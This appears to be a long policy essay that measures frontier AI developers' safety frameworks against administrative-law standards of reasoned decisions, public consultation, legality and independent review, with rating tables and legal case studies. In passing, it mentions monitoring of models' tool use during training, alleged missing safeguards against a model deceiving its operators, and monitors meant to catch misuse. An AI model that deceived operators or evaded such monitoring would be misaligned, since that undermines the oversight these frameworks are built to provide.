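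OpenAI did consider an option between full release and no release. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later. It did not explain why it rejected another obvious option, finishing its revision of the framework first. This resembles the omission in State Farm, where the regulator did not explain why it had not required airbags. The 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical, and it called for a halt to development until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described the safeguards it had chosen, but did not explain in either its 1 September statement or the system card's chapter on preparedness why a framework it had found too narrow two weeks earlier was adequate for this decision.

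American judges defer heavily to agencies' scientific predictions, so they would probably uphold the finding that Astra was Critical. But they would probably send the explanation for releasing it back to the company for more work.

A fuller explanation might take the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's framework already lists claims that such an argument could use, for example that malicious users cannot get the model to use its dangerous ability, or that monitors will catch them before they do unacceptable harm. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published less than four weeks after Astra's release, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing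 any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

### How the frameworks score

The missing link in the Astra decision is a common weakness. In their December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies tend to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that has not said how much risk it would accept cannot easily show that its safeguards are sufficient.

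The study's weighted criteria fall into four groups. The "best practice" column combines the highest score on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (decisions, audit, transparency) | 20% | 75% |

The overall best-practice score of 54% equals the unweighted average of the four groups' scores. The gap is widest in governance, possibly because companies can copy governance methods from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has identified.

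Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a change log and reasons, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic and OpenAI do better than most on this point, since both publish change logs, and Anthropic explained at some length why it gave up its commitment to pause.

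The study gives supporting quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores, so companies can dispute them individually. The scores still involve judgement, and they record whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. They are also becoming outdated, because Anthropic has replaced the policy that earned the top score. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is newer, but it does not update these scores because it grades safety practices much more broadly.

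### Who answers the critics?

No developer appears to regularly answer outside critics point by point. Anthropic comes closest in its written policy. It will ask external reviewers to publish their disagreements with a Risk Report, but its rules for those reviews do not require it to reply. OpenAI revised the Astra system card six days after release to say more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. The change log does not record whether a critic had raised the point.

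A published reply could be short. OpenAI could have responded to Irregular's result in a paragraph, and Anthropic could use each Risk Report to list and answer the main objections to the previous one.

All five companies partly meet the standard of reason-giving on the three-grade scale set out earlier, because they give some explanation but don't routinely answer objections. The ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rest on less evidence than those for the other two. Even where the law requires a framework, the companies choose how fully to explain most individual decisions.

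| Developer | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly meets it, and comes closest | Detailed duty to explain risks, benefits and past decisions; no duty to discuss alternatives or reply to critics |
| OpenAI | Partly meets it | Extensive evidence on the day of release; the full argument that the safeguards suffice stays inside the company |
| Google DeepMind | Partly meets it | Compares test results with its thresholds; says little about how its councils reach decisions |
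| Meta | Partly meets it | Explains its rules better than its individual releases |
| xAI | Barely meets even the middle grade | Limits that outsiders can check, with little explanation of why they are safe; late publication for Grok 4 |

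## Do outsiders get notice and a chance to comment?

A developer that asked for objections early enough could answer some of them before acting. Since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, American agencies have generally had to invite comments before making a rule. The agency first publishes the proposed rule and the evidence behind it. Anyone, including people in other countries, then usually has 30 to 60 days to respond in writing. Officials must consider the responses and may change the proposal. The agency then publishes the final rule with answers to the significant comments, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. If the final rule differs so much from the proposal that nobody could have anticipated it, a court can make the agency start again.

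Comments are most useful before a rule takes effect. After that, the officials who wrote it have a reason to defend it, and other people have begun to rely on it.

The Act also has exceptions. An agency can skip the procedure for rules about its own internal organisation. In an emergency it can put a rule into force at once, and agencies that do this often take comments afterwards.

### A consultation without a treaty

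Nobody could have forced the Basel Committee to consult on its bank capital rules. Kingsbury and colleagues explain that the committee brings central bankers together outside any treaty, and that its agreements are not legally binding, although they can be highly effective.

In June 1999 the committee proposed to replace its 1988 rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses. It posted the proposal online and invited comments, then did the same with a much fuller draft in January 2001 and another in April 2003. The 2001 draft drew more than 250 responses. In October 2003 the committee announced that it would change how the rules treated losses that banks already expect, a point banks had criticised. It explained the change and invited comments on that too. It published the final text in June 2004.

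A frontier developer could copy every step of this process. The subject was at least as technical as a capability threshold, and the people affected lived all over the world. Five years would be far too long for AI, but three rounds of redrafting took up most of that time, and a developer could limit itself to one.

The committee did have a stronger motive to ask for comments than an AI developer has. Its rules would have achieved nothing unless national regulators adopted them, and it needed information that only the banks had. A developer can carry out its own framework without anyone's agreement.

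### Who can change a framework

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must record the changes in a change log and publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a rule that day. The Trust is the only body besides management and the board with a role in the process, and the clause does not give it a veto.

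OpenAI changes its Preparedness Framework through the same process it uses for decisions on models. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them, though the board may reverse a decision. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but the clause on updates contains nothing about showing a draft to anyone outside the company.

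The people who can propose updates to OpenAI's separate legal-compliance document include the head of safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI allows itself 30 days after an update to publish the change log, whereas an American agency normally has to publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

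The other three developers have also consulted outsiders little, or only informally. When Google DeepMind launched its framework in May 2024, it expected the text to evolve as it worked with industry, academia and government, but it released new versions in February and September 2025 as finished documents. Meta's 2025 framework provides for exercises in which outside experts help the company imagine how a catastrophe might happen. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a full version that August, but it does not appear to have set a comment period or published any responses to comments.

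METR found update procedures in all twelve frameworks, but it looked only for an intention to update the policy periodically and a protocol for doing so, neither of which has to involve the public.

### Five versions in five months

Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, 3.1 on 2 April, 3.2 on 29 April, 3.3 on 26 May and 3.4 on 8 July. It had issued four versions in the previous 29 months. The longest gap between consecutive versions from 3.0 to 3.4 was 43 days, too short for a 60-day comment period.

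Some of the changes hardly needed public comment. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports, and several other edits only tidied the wording. But version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which determines when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections. The people this threshold is meant to protect had no chance to comment before it changed.

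A public draft might have caught an ambiguity in another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, Anthropic described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After publication, readers pointed out that parts of the new policy were unclear. On its update page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that this phrase could mean doubling either the rate at which AI abilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 adopted the first meaning.

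Anthropic revised the definition again in July after further discussion, this time to address cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. It decided that such cases would not count. The definition matters because two of the company's commitments to delay development if necessary depend on whether a model is "highly capable", a term the threshold is meant to reflect.

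Anthropic listened to its readers, but they were commenting on a policy already in force. It regards the April changes as clarifications. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons (redlines), which make changes much easier to see. It lists redlines for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but none for 3.0, the rewrite that dropped the company's promise to pause unilaterally.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI had a better opportunity to consult, because it announced the rewrite of its framework before publishing a new text. It made the announcement on 18 August 2026, after the breach of Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the old document dated from 2023. OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply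 a reaction to the breach.

Most of what OpenAI published that day described measures it had already adopted. It now required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or testing. If the monitoring flagged a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to confirm that it was a false alarm and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

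OpenAI said much less about the framework itself. It did not name the outside organisations it intended to involve, give a date, post a draft or ask for comments. Its notice resembled the advance notice that American agencies sometimes publish when they are considering a rule, but without the list of questions for the public.

There was also some doubt about who inside the company would do the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

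On 28 September, OpenAI released early guidelines for safety cases in training and said that it was working on a framework to codify them. This is the closest it has come to a public draft, since outsiders can at least criticise the guidelines before they become rules. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They are to assess how well OpenAI's protections work, which they could do without commenting on what the framework should require.

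Two days later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its practices from training to deployment. By early December, the company did not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework or a draft of one.

OpenAI had time to take comments on the rewrite. More than fifteen weeks passed between the announcement and early December, enough for a 60-day comment period and several weeks of reading the replies. OpenAI could reasonably reply that AI moves too fast for notice and comment, but that is a better defence of the security controls it imposed in August, because nobody would want a company to wait 60 days before containing a dangerous model. The need for secrecy is a reason not to publish a plan of its defences, but OpenAI already publishes its thresholds and could publish proposed ones just as safely.

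### The experts and everyone else

Developers do consult outsiders. OpenAI credited "insights from external experts" for some of the 2025 changes to its framework. Besides the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI may consult academics, independent experts, the US government, the European Commission and other government agencies about the risks its legal-compliance document should cover.

Companies have good reasons to consult experts privately. A virologist can discuss details that nobody should put online, and a few specialists can reply within days. American officials also talk to experts before they propose a rule. But if a company consults only in private, it chooses whom to ask, and the public usually does not learn what the experts advised or whether the company followed their advice.

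Everyone else has to react afterwards. When OpenAI released the 2025 version, Fortune (2025) reported that AI safety and security experts disagreed about the changes, and that several praised the company on social media for publishing the update. Some may well have had useful objections, but OpenAI had no procedure that required it to consider them.

Richard Stewart, one of the founders of global administrative law, calls the broader problem "disregard", meaning the unjustified neglect of weaker groups and vulnerable individuals. *Remedying Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (Stewart 2014) argues that global regulators systematically pay more attention to powerful states and well-organised businesses. Disregard occurs when individual regulators make decisions. It also affects which regulators exist, since the strongest regimes serve dominant states and businesses, while those meant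 to protect weaker groups are often ineffective or missing.

One of Stewart's examples is the UN sanctions against Al-Barakaat, a money-transfer company that was Somalia's largest employer. The sanctions cut off tens of thousands of Somalis from money that relatives abroad were sending them. These people suffered much of the harm even though the sanctions were not aimed at them.

OpenAI's list of advisers is a fairly clear example of disregard within a company's decisions. The list names American and European authorities, but Nigeria's or Indonesia's health ministry would have to come under "other government agencies", and neither can count on OpenAI asking for its views.

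The choice of risks may show the same bias. After dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI included harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, in its 2026 legal-compliance document. The EU's code of practice, which that document is designed to satisfy, lists harmful manipulation among the risks companies must assess. Europeans had a regulator that could put the subject back on a list of risks, while voters in most other countries did not, although they may benefit if OpenAI applies the same protections everywhere.

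Even the definition of a catastrophe in OpenAI's legal-compliance document can favour richer places. One test is $1 billion in damage, and the same physical destruction is less likely to reach that amount in a country where buildings and equipment are cheaper. The alternative test, based on the number of deaths, does not have this problem.

People outside the United States and Europe may still be equally protected from some risks. A filter that stops someone from making a pathogen, for example, protects a family in Lagos as well as one in Boston. Stewart accepts that a regulator can leave people out of its procedure without neglecting their interests in the result.

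Cybersecurity is a harder case, because the safeguards may protect some people better than others. OpenAI planned to give defenders access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, but a hospital in a poor country may run old software and have nobody who knows how to apply. Its staff could tell OpenAI what proof of identity they can provide and how much help they would need, which a security expert in California might not think to ask about.

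Wider consultation is practical. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes testing GPT-4o, an earlier model, with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. The testers looked for faults in the model and did not comment on the company's rules, but OpenAI could send a draft framework to a similar group.

If a developer only posted a draft in English, it would probably hear mainly from well-resourced commenters. Banks and their trade associations were prominent in the Basel consultation because they had the staff and the motive to respond. To hear from others, the developer would need to translate its main proposals and approach hospitals, health ministries and civil society groups directly. It could also publish a list of who had replied, so that readers could see who was missing.

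### Ratings for participation

None of the five developers fully meets the standard of participation. Their consultation on their frameworks appears to be voluntary. The ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are provisional.

| Developer | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly meets it | Consults the Trust before a change and has clarified its wording after readers' comments; does not commit to publishing drafts |
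| OpenAI | Partly meets it | Consults experts of its choice and announced its 2026 rewrite early; no draft or call for comments so far |
| Google DeepMind | Partly meets it | Works with outside experts, but has released new versions as finished texts |
| Meta | Partly meets it | Uses outside experts to help identify threats; no sign of public consultation on the rules |
| xAI | Barely meets the middle grade | Published a draft six months before the full version, but apparently without a comment period or answers |

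## Must a company follow its own framework, and may it weaken it?

People who had no say in a framework can still try to hold the company to what it published. They will achieve little if executives can ignore the framework or rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Courts have faced both problems with public agencies. Broadly, an agency has to follow its rules while they are in force, but it may change them if it does so openly.

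### What courts require of agencies

Joseph Accardi entered the United States from Canada in 1932 without a visa. He admitted that the government could deport him but asked for a reprieve. The Attorney General's regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to use its own judgement in such cases, although the Attorney General appointed its members and could dismiss them. Accardi alleged that before the Board ruled against him, the Attorney General had sent it a confidential list of a hundred "unsavory characters" to deport, with Accardi's name on it.

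In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Attorney General could not dictate a decision of the Board of Immigration Appeals while a regulation left that decision to the Board. The majority reasoned that an official who hands a decision to someone else by rule must respect that rule until he changes it. The dissenters objected that the Board was the Attorney General's own creation and that its decisions were legally his. A chief executive who overrules an internal safety committee could make much the same argument.

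A person who wins on this ground gets only the correct procedure. Accardi got his chance to prove the allegation and failed, and in 1955 the US Supreme Court let that result stand. Two years later, the Court overturned a diplomat's dismissal because the department's regulations required the Secretary of State to consider the complete file, and he had made no attempt to do so.

An agency may, however, change its rules. For decades the American broadcasting regulator, the FCC, tolerated a single swear word on live television, but in 2004 it stopped. The US Supreme Court upheld the change in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009). An agency must show that it knows it is changing course, and may not silently depart from a policy or disregard rules "still on the books". It needs good reasons for the new policy but doesn't have to prove that they are better than the old ones. It must explain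 itself more fully if the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, or if people have seriously relied on the old one. The FCC met this standard because it openly disowned its earlier rulings. It also declined to fine broadcasters for programmes they had aired before the change.

The US Supreme Court (2025) restated this test in a case where makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that government guidance had misled them about what their applications needed. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the test covers guidance that does not bind the agency. A voluntary safety framework is closer to such guidance than to a regulation, so there is some doubt, even in American law, about how far *Fox* would apply.

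English law gives more direct protection to people who were promised something. Moffett explains in *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* that a public authority's express promise or past practice may create a legitimate expectation that it will act accordingly. In the leading case, *Coughlan*, a health authority had promised severely disabled patients a home for life and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise. *Stuck at a Crossroad* credits that ruling with finally confirming that English law can protect the promised benefit itself, and not only a right to be heard before losing it. The promise must be clear and free of relevant qualifications. According to *The Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations*, reliance also played a major role in justifying protection in many of the cases where courts gave it.

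### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund explain that this implied the company would pause if a model's capabilities outpaced its safeguards.

The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version widened this exception considerably. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic did so, it promised to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

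Version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter safeguards that it only recommends to the whole industry. For example, Anthropic had committed to security for future models strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing their weights, but version 3.0 only recommends it. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

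Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were lax. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused and others did not, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

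Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, gave a more practical defence, speaking for himself and not the company. The old policy would soon have required protection against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think staff had made unreasonable calls, but wanted to remove the pressure.

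Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. Anthropic had activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work amid such uncertainty might seem to be raising a false alarm, and its competitors could carry on.

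Karnofsky took much the same view of changing promises as the *Fox* court, arguing that people should judge a revision on its merits and not presume that a looser rule is a worse one. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving many people the impression that it had bound itself.

### Had anyone relied on it?

That impression is central to the critics' case. One critic reported more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees said the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not give in to temptation later. An Anthropic researcher who had defended the policy replied that the earlier statements were about what the text required, which was clear, not about whether the text might change. The critic compared this to a website that promises never to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them.

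Some people may also have relied on the promise. According to the same critic, people who wanted American companies to race China dismissed the danger of China stealing the resulting models, because Anthropic had committed to security that would prevent it. Their case for racing fails if they were wrong about the security.

A claim of legitimate expectations would probably fail even if Anthropic were a public authority. The policy contained both an exception and a procedure for changing it, so its promise was qualified. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns against basing claims on official guidance because guidance is often qualified or expressed only as opinion. American law would be no more favorable to the claim. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the Court's view that a belief about how an agency will use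 its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. A belief that Anthropic's executives would choose to pause is rather similar.

The best claim would come from someone who gave something up, such as an engineer who turned down another job because Anthropic's staff had said the commitment was firm. But a doctrine that depends on reliance does very little for the people with the most at stake, those a catastrophe would harm, because most of them did not know about the promise.

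Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the change but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last option as the most honest. They also worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

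### Promises that depend on rivals

In place of the old commitment, version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of leading research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
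| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it has caught up |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

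Suppose Anthropic and three competitors all have highly capable models, and two of the competitors are careful but the third is not. Anthropic has no lead, so the first duty to delay does not apply. The second does not apply either, because it holds only when every competitor is careful. A single reckless company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from both duties. This follows from the collective-action argument, but it means neither duty covers the kind of race that worries Anthropic most.

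The duties are also hard to enforce because Anthropic itself judges the evidence about its rivals. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. It would be very hard for an outsider to show that Anthropic had "clear evidence" of a lead and went ahead anyway.

Other developers have similar exceptions. OpenAI's, described earlier, lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI keeps the structure that Anthropic abandoned, in which strict safeguards are the default and there is a procedure for lowering them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. Under it, the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

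Meta's framework can become more permissive without any change to its text, so Meta needs no separate exception. Its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and each dangerous model that a competitor releases makes it less likely that Meta's next one will meet that test.

When METR promoted the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, it recommended including an exception for when rivals were careless. A company that used the exception should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has a milder requirement. If the company goes ahead partly because others are dangerous anyway, its Risk Report must acknowledge significant risks from its own models.

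### Accusations of rule-breaking

The clearest accusation that a developer broke a standing rule concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its operators, and that OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It judged from indirect tests that this model could not, and said it would clarify the text.

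American courts sometimes accept an agency's reading of its own rule, but only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. They are suspicious of a reading that an agency invents to defend itself after a challenge. OpenAI did somewhat better than that, because it had given its interpretation in the model's safety report before the Midas Project complained. Still, the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation, and no independent body ruled on whether that interpretation was right.

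In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing a safety report at the same time. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The complaint relied on the Seoul pledge rather than Google DeepMind's own framework, so it is weaker evidence of a breach than the complaint against OpenAI.

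Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it concluded that the delay and some other shortcomings had posed minimal risk. That month it also raised the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That may well be true, but a company that loosens a rule soon after failing to meet it invites suspicion, and outsiders can judge the change only if the company publishes its reason.

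The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team is partly about what counts as disbanding a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had shut the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI responded, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The article acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

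In both accounts, different people were responsible for different risks. Moving staff around does not by itself break a framework. It would raise a question of legality if a test or report the framework requires stopped happening because nobody was responsible for it, but the Financial Times report, as Constantin relays it, contains no such allegation.

### Is a rule that a company can repeal really a rule?

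Under *Accardi*, Anthropic's adoption of version 3.0 would not be a breach. The decision applies to a rule only while the rule is in force, and Anthropic replaced the old text through its own procedure before relying on the new one. It would have been a breach if the company had trained a model that the old policy prohibited and only then changed the policy.

The result under *Fox* would be mixed. Anthropic announced that it was dropping the commitment to pause and gave a serious reason, based on a prediction about competitors. American courts generally defer to such predictions. But the same version of the policy also removed radiological and nuclear risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in it, so Anthropic would probably fail on that point. A court might also ask why the policy does not discuss the people who had taken the old commitment as binding, although it would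 first have to decide that their reliance was serious enough to count.

Public agencies can repeal their rules, so a developer's power to repeal its framework does not by itself conflict with the rule of law. But an agency usually has to consult first, and a court can stop the repeal if the agency's reasons are poor, whereas a developer's board can approve a new text that takes effect the same day. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules fail as law when they change so often that people cannot use them to guide their conduct. Frequent revision could undermine a safety framework in the same way, although many of Anthropic's edits so far have been small.

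A revocable rule can still restrain a company. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and the change took a year, which suggests that even a voluntary commitment can be hard to abandon. Executives who want to break it have to do so in public or hope that nobody notices. Such a rule satisfies legality in a narrow sense because it prevents secret departures, but it gives outsiders little assurance that a safeguard will still be in place when the company develops a dangerous model.

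On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the weights. Eight days later, it activated that standard for the first time. Anthropic explained that misuse by large numbers of ordinary users was a more likely danger than theft by a few employees. The change satisfied *Accardi*, and the explanation probably satisfied *Fox*, but Anthropic had loosened the standard just before it had to comply with it.

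A developer could prevent this without giving up its power to amend. It could apply a looser rule only to models whose training begins after the change, much as the FCC declined to fine broadcasters for earlier programmes. It could also delay any looser rule for 60 days while applying stricter ones at once.

### Ratings for legality

California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law but lets them amend those frameworks if they publish a justification. Anthropic and OpenAI handle such legal requirements in separate documents, so the legal duty may not apply to their voluntary policies. The ratings below concern the voluntary frameworks, and the ratings for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are provisional.

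| Developer | Rating | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly meets it | Changes its rules openly and has some definite duties, such as regular Risk Reports; its duties to delay depend on its own judgement of its rivals |
| OpenAI | Partly meets it, but disputed | Has definite thresholds and a procedure for relaxing safeguards; interpreted an unclear rule in its own favour for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Google DeepMind | Partly meets it | Makes its protocols depend on what others do, so a breach would be hard to show |
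| Meta | Partly meets it | Uses a test that loosens as competitors release dangerous models |
| xAI | Barely meets the middle grade | Sets numerical limits that it could clearly break, but took six months to publish a full framework that its draft had promised within three |

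## Who can review a company's safety decision?

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI judged the complaint itself, and the Midas Project had nobody to appeal to. If a public agency had been accused of breaking its own rules, someone with a stake in the matter could usually have asked a court to decide whether it had.

A body other than a court can review a company's safety decision, but it should be independent of the people who made the decision and have access to the record, meaning the evidence they relied on. The people affected need standing, which is the right to bring a complaint. The reviewer should apply a publicly stated test, and its findings should have some power over the outcome.

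### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

In the 1980s the World Bank agreed to help pay for a dam on India's Narmada river that would displace more than 100,000 people. In 1992 an outside inquiry found that the Bank had not followed its own resettlement policies. The Bank created the Inspection Panel the next year.

The Panel has three members, who each serve a single five-year term and can never work for the Bank afterwards. Two or more people who fear harm from a project can complain to the Panel if they have already raised the problem with the Bank's staff and were not satisfied with the answer. They must argue that the Bank broke its own policies. The Panel cannot consider complaints that the policies are too weak. If the Bank's board approves an investigation, the Panel reads the files, interviews staff, usually visits the site and reports its findings. Management then proposes a response,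 and the board decides what to do.

The Panel therefore does well on everything except power, though its reports can still matter. The first complaint it received, in 1994, came from Nepalis who objected to a planned dam called Arun III. The Panel could not order the Bank to withdraw from the project, but after the Panel investigated, the Bank's new president did so in 1995.

An AI developer could easily copy the Panel's test, since nobody would first have to agree on how safe is safe enough. But a vague framework would leave the reviewer with little to enforce.

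Standing is harder to copy because an engineered pandemic could kill almost anyone, whereas the people living in a valley that a dam will flood are easy to identify. A developer might accept complaints from organisations that represent likely victims, such as hospital associations and health ministries. The Panel received fewer than 200 complaints in its first thirty years, partly because complainants had to link a specific harm to a breach of policy. A company with a billion users would probably receive more, but the same requirement would help limit the number.

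### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has already set up an outside reviewer for a different kind of decision. Since 2020, people have been able to appeal Meta's decisions about posts on its social networks to the Oversight Board, whose members include academics, journalists and former politicians. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and cannot take the money back. Each year, the Board chooses at most a few dozen cases from hundreds of thousands of appeals. Its ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law.

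The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom the company suspended indefinitely from Facebook in January 2021. The Board agreed that the suspension was justified but objected that the company's rules did not allow an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty within its rules, and the company chose a two-year suspension. The company had refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions.

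Meta's Oversight Board has much less power over the company's rules than over individual content decisions. Its policy recommendations are only advice, although Meta has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could only criticise the company for acting hastily.

Meta does not appear to have given its Oversight Board any role in releasing AI models. A developer could still adopt Meta's duty to respond to recommendations within 60 days, which would require it to answer its critics without giving them control over its models.

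### Review inside the company

Most review of AI safety decisions happens inside the companies. Insiders can see the evidence, and some have real power, but affected outsiders usually cannot ask them to use that power.

OpenAI's most powerful internal reviewer is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds permit it. The Inspection Panel has no comparable power. But a hospital that thinks OpenAI has misjudged a model has no right to a hearing before the committee.

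At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report first and then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer carries out the policy, approves decisions under it, interprets unclear wording and receives reports of violations, roles that a public agency would probably separate.

Anthropic has added some protection against this conflict of interest. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they can choose to report it to an executive who does not work under the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect whoever reported the breach from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It must promptly notify the board if it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, but telling the public is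 optional. OpenAI's framework also lets employees report suspected breaches, which the company promises to track and investigate.

The 200 or more employees who see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports may be its best-informed critics. They can object if the public version omits too much, and Anthropic says its contracts will not stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But their careers at the company, and the shares many of them own in it, may discourage them from objecting.

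In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the company's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned. Claude may well notice errors in the argument, but it is hardly independent of the company.

### Anthropic's external reviewers

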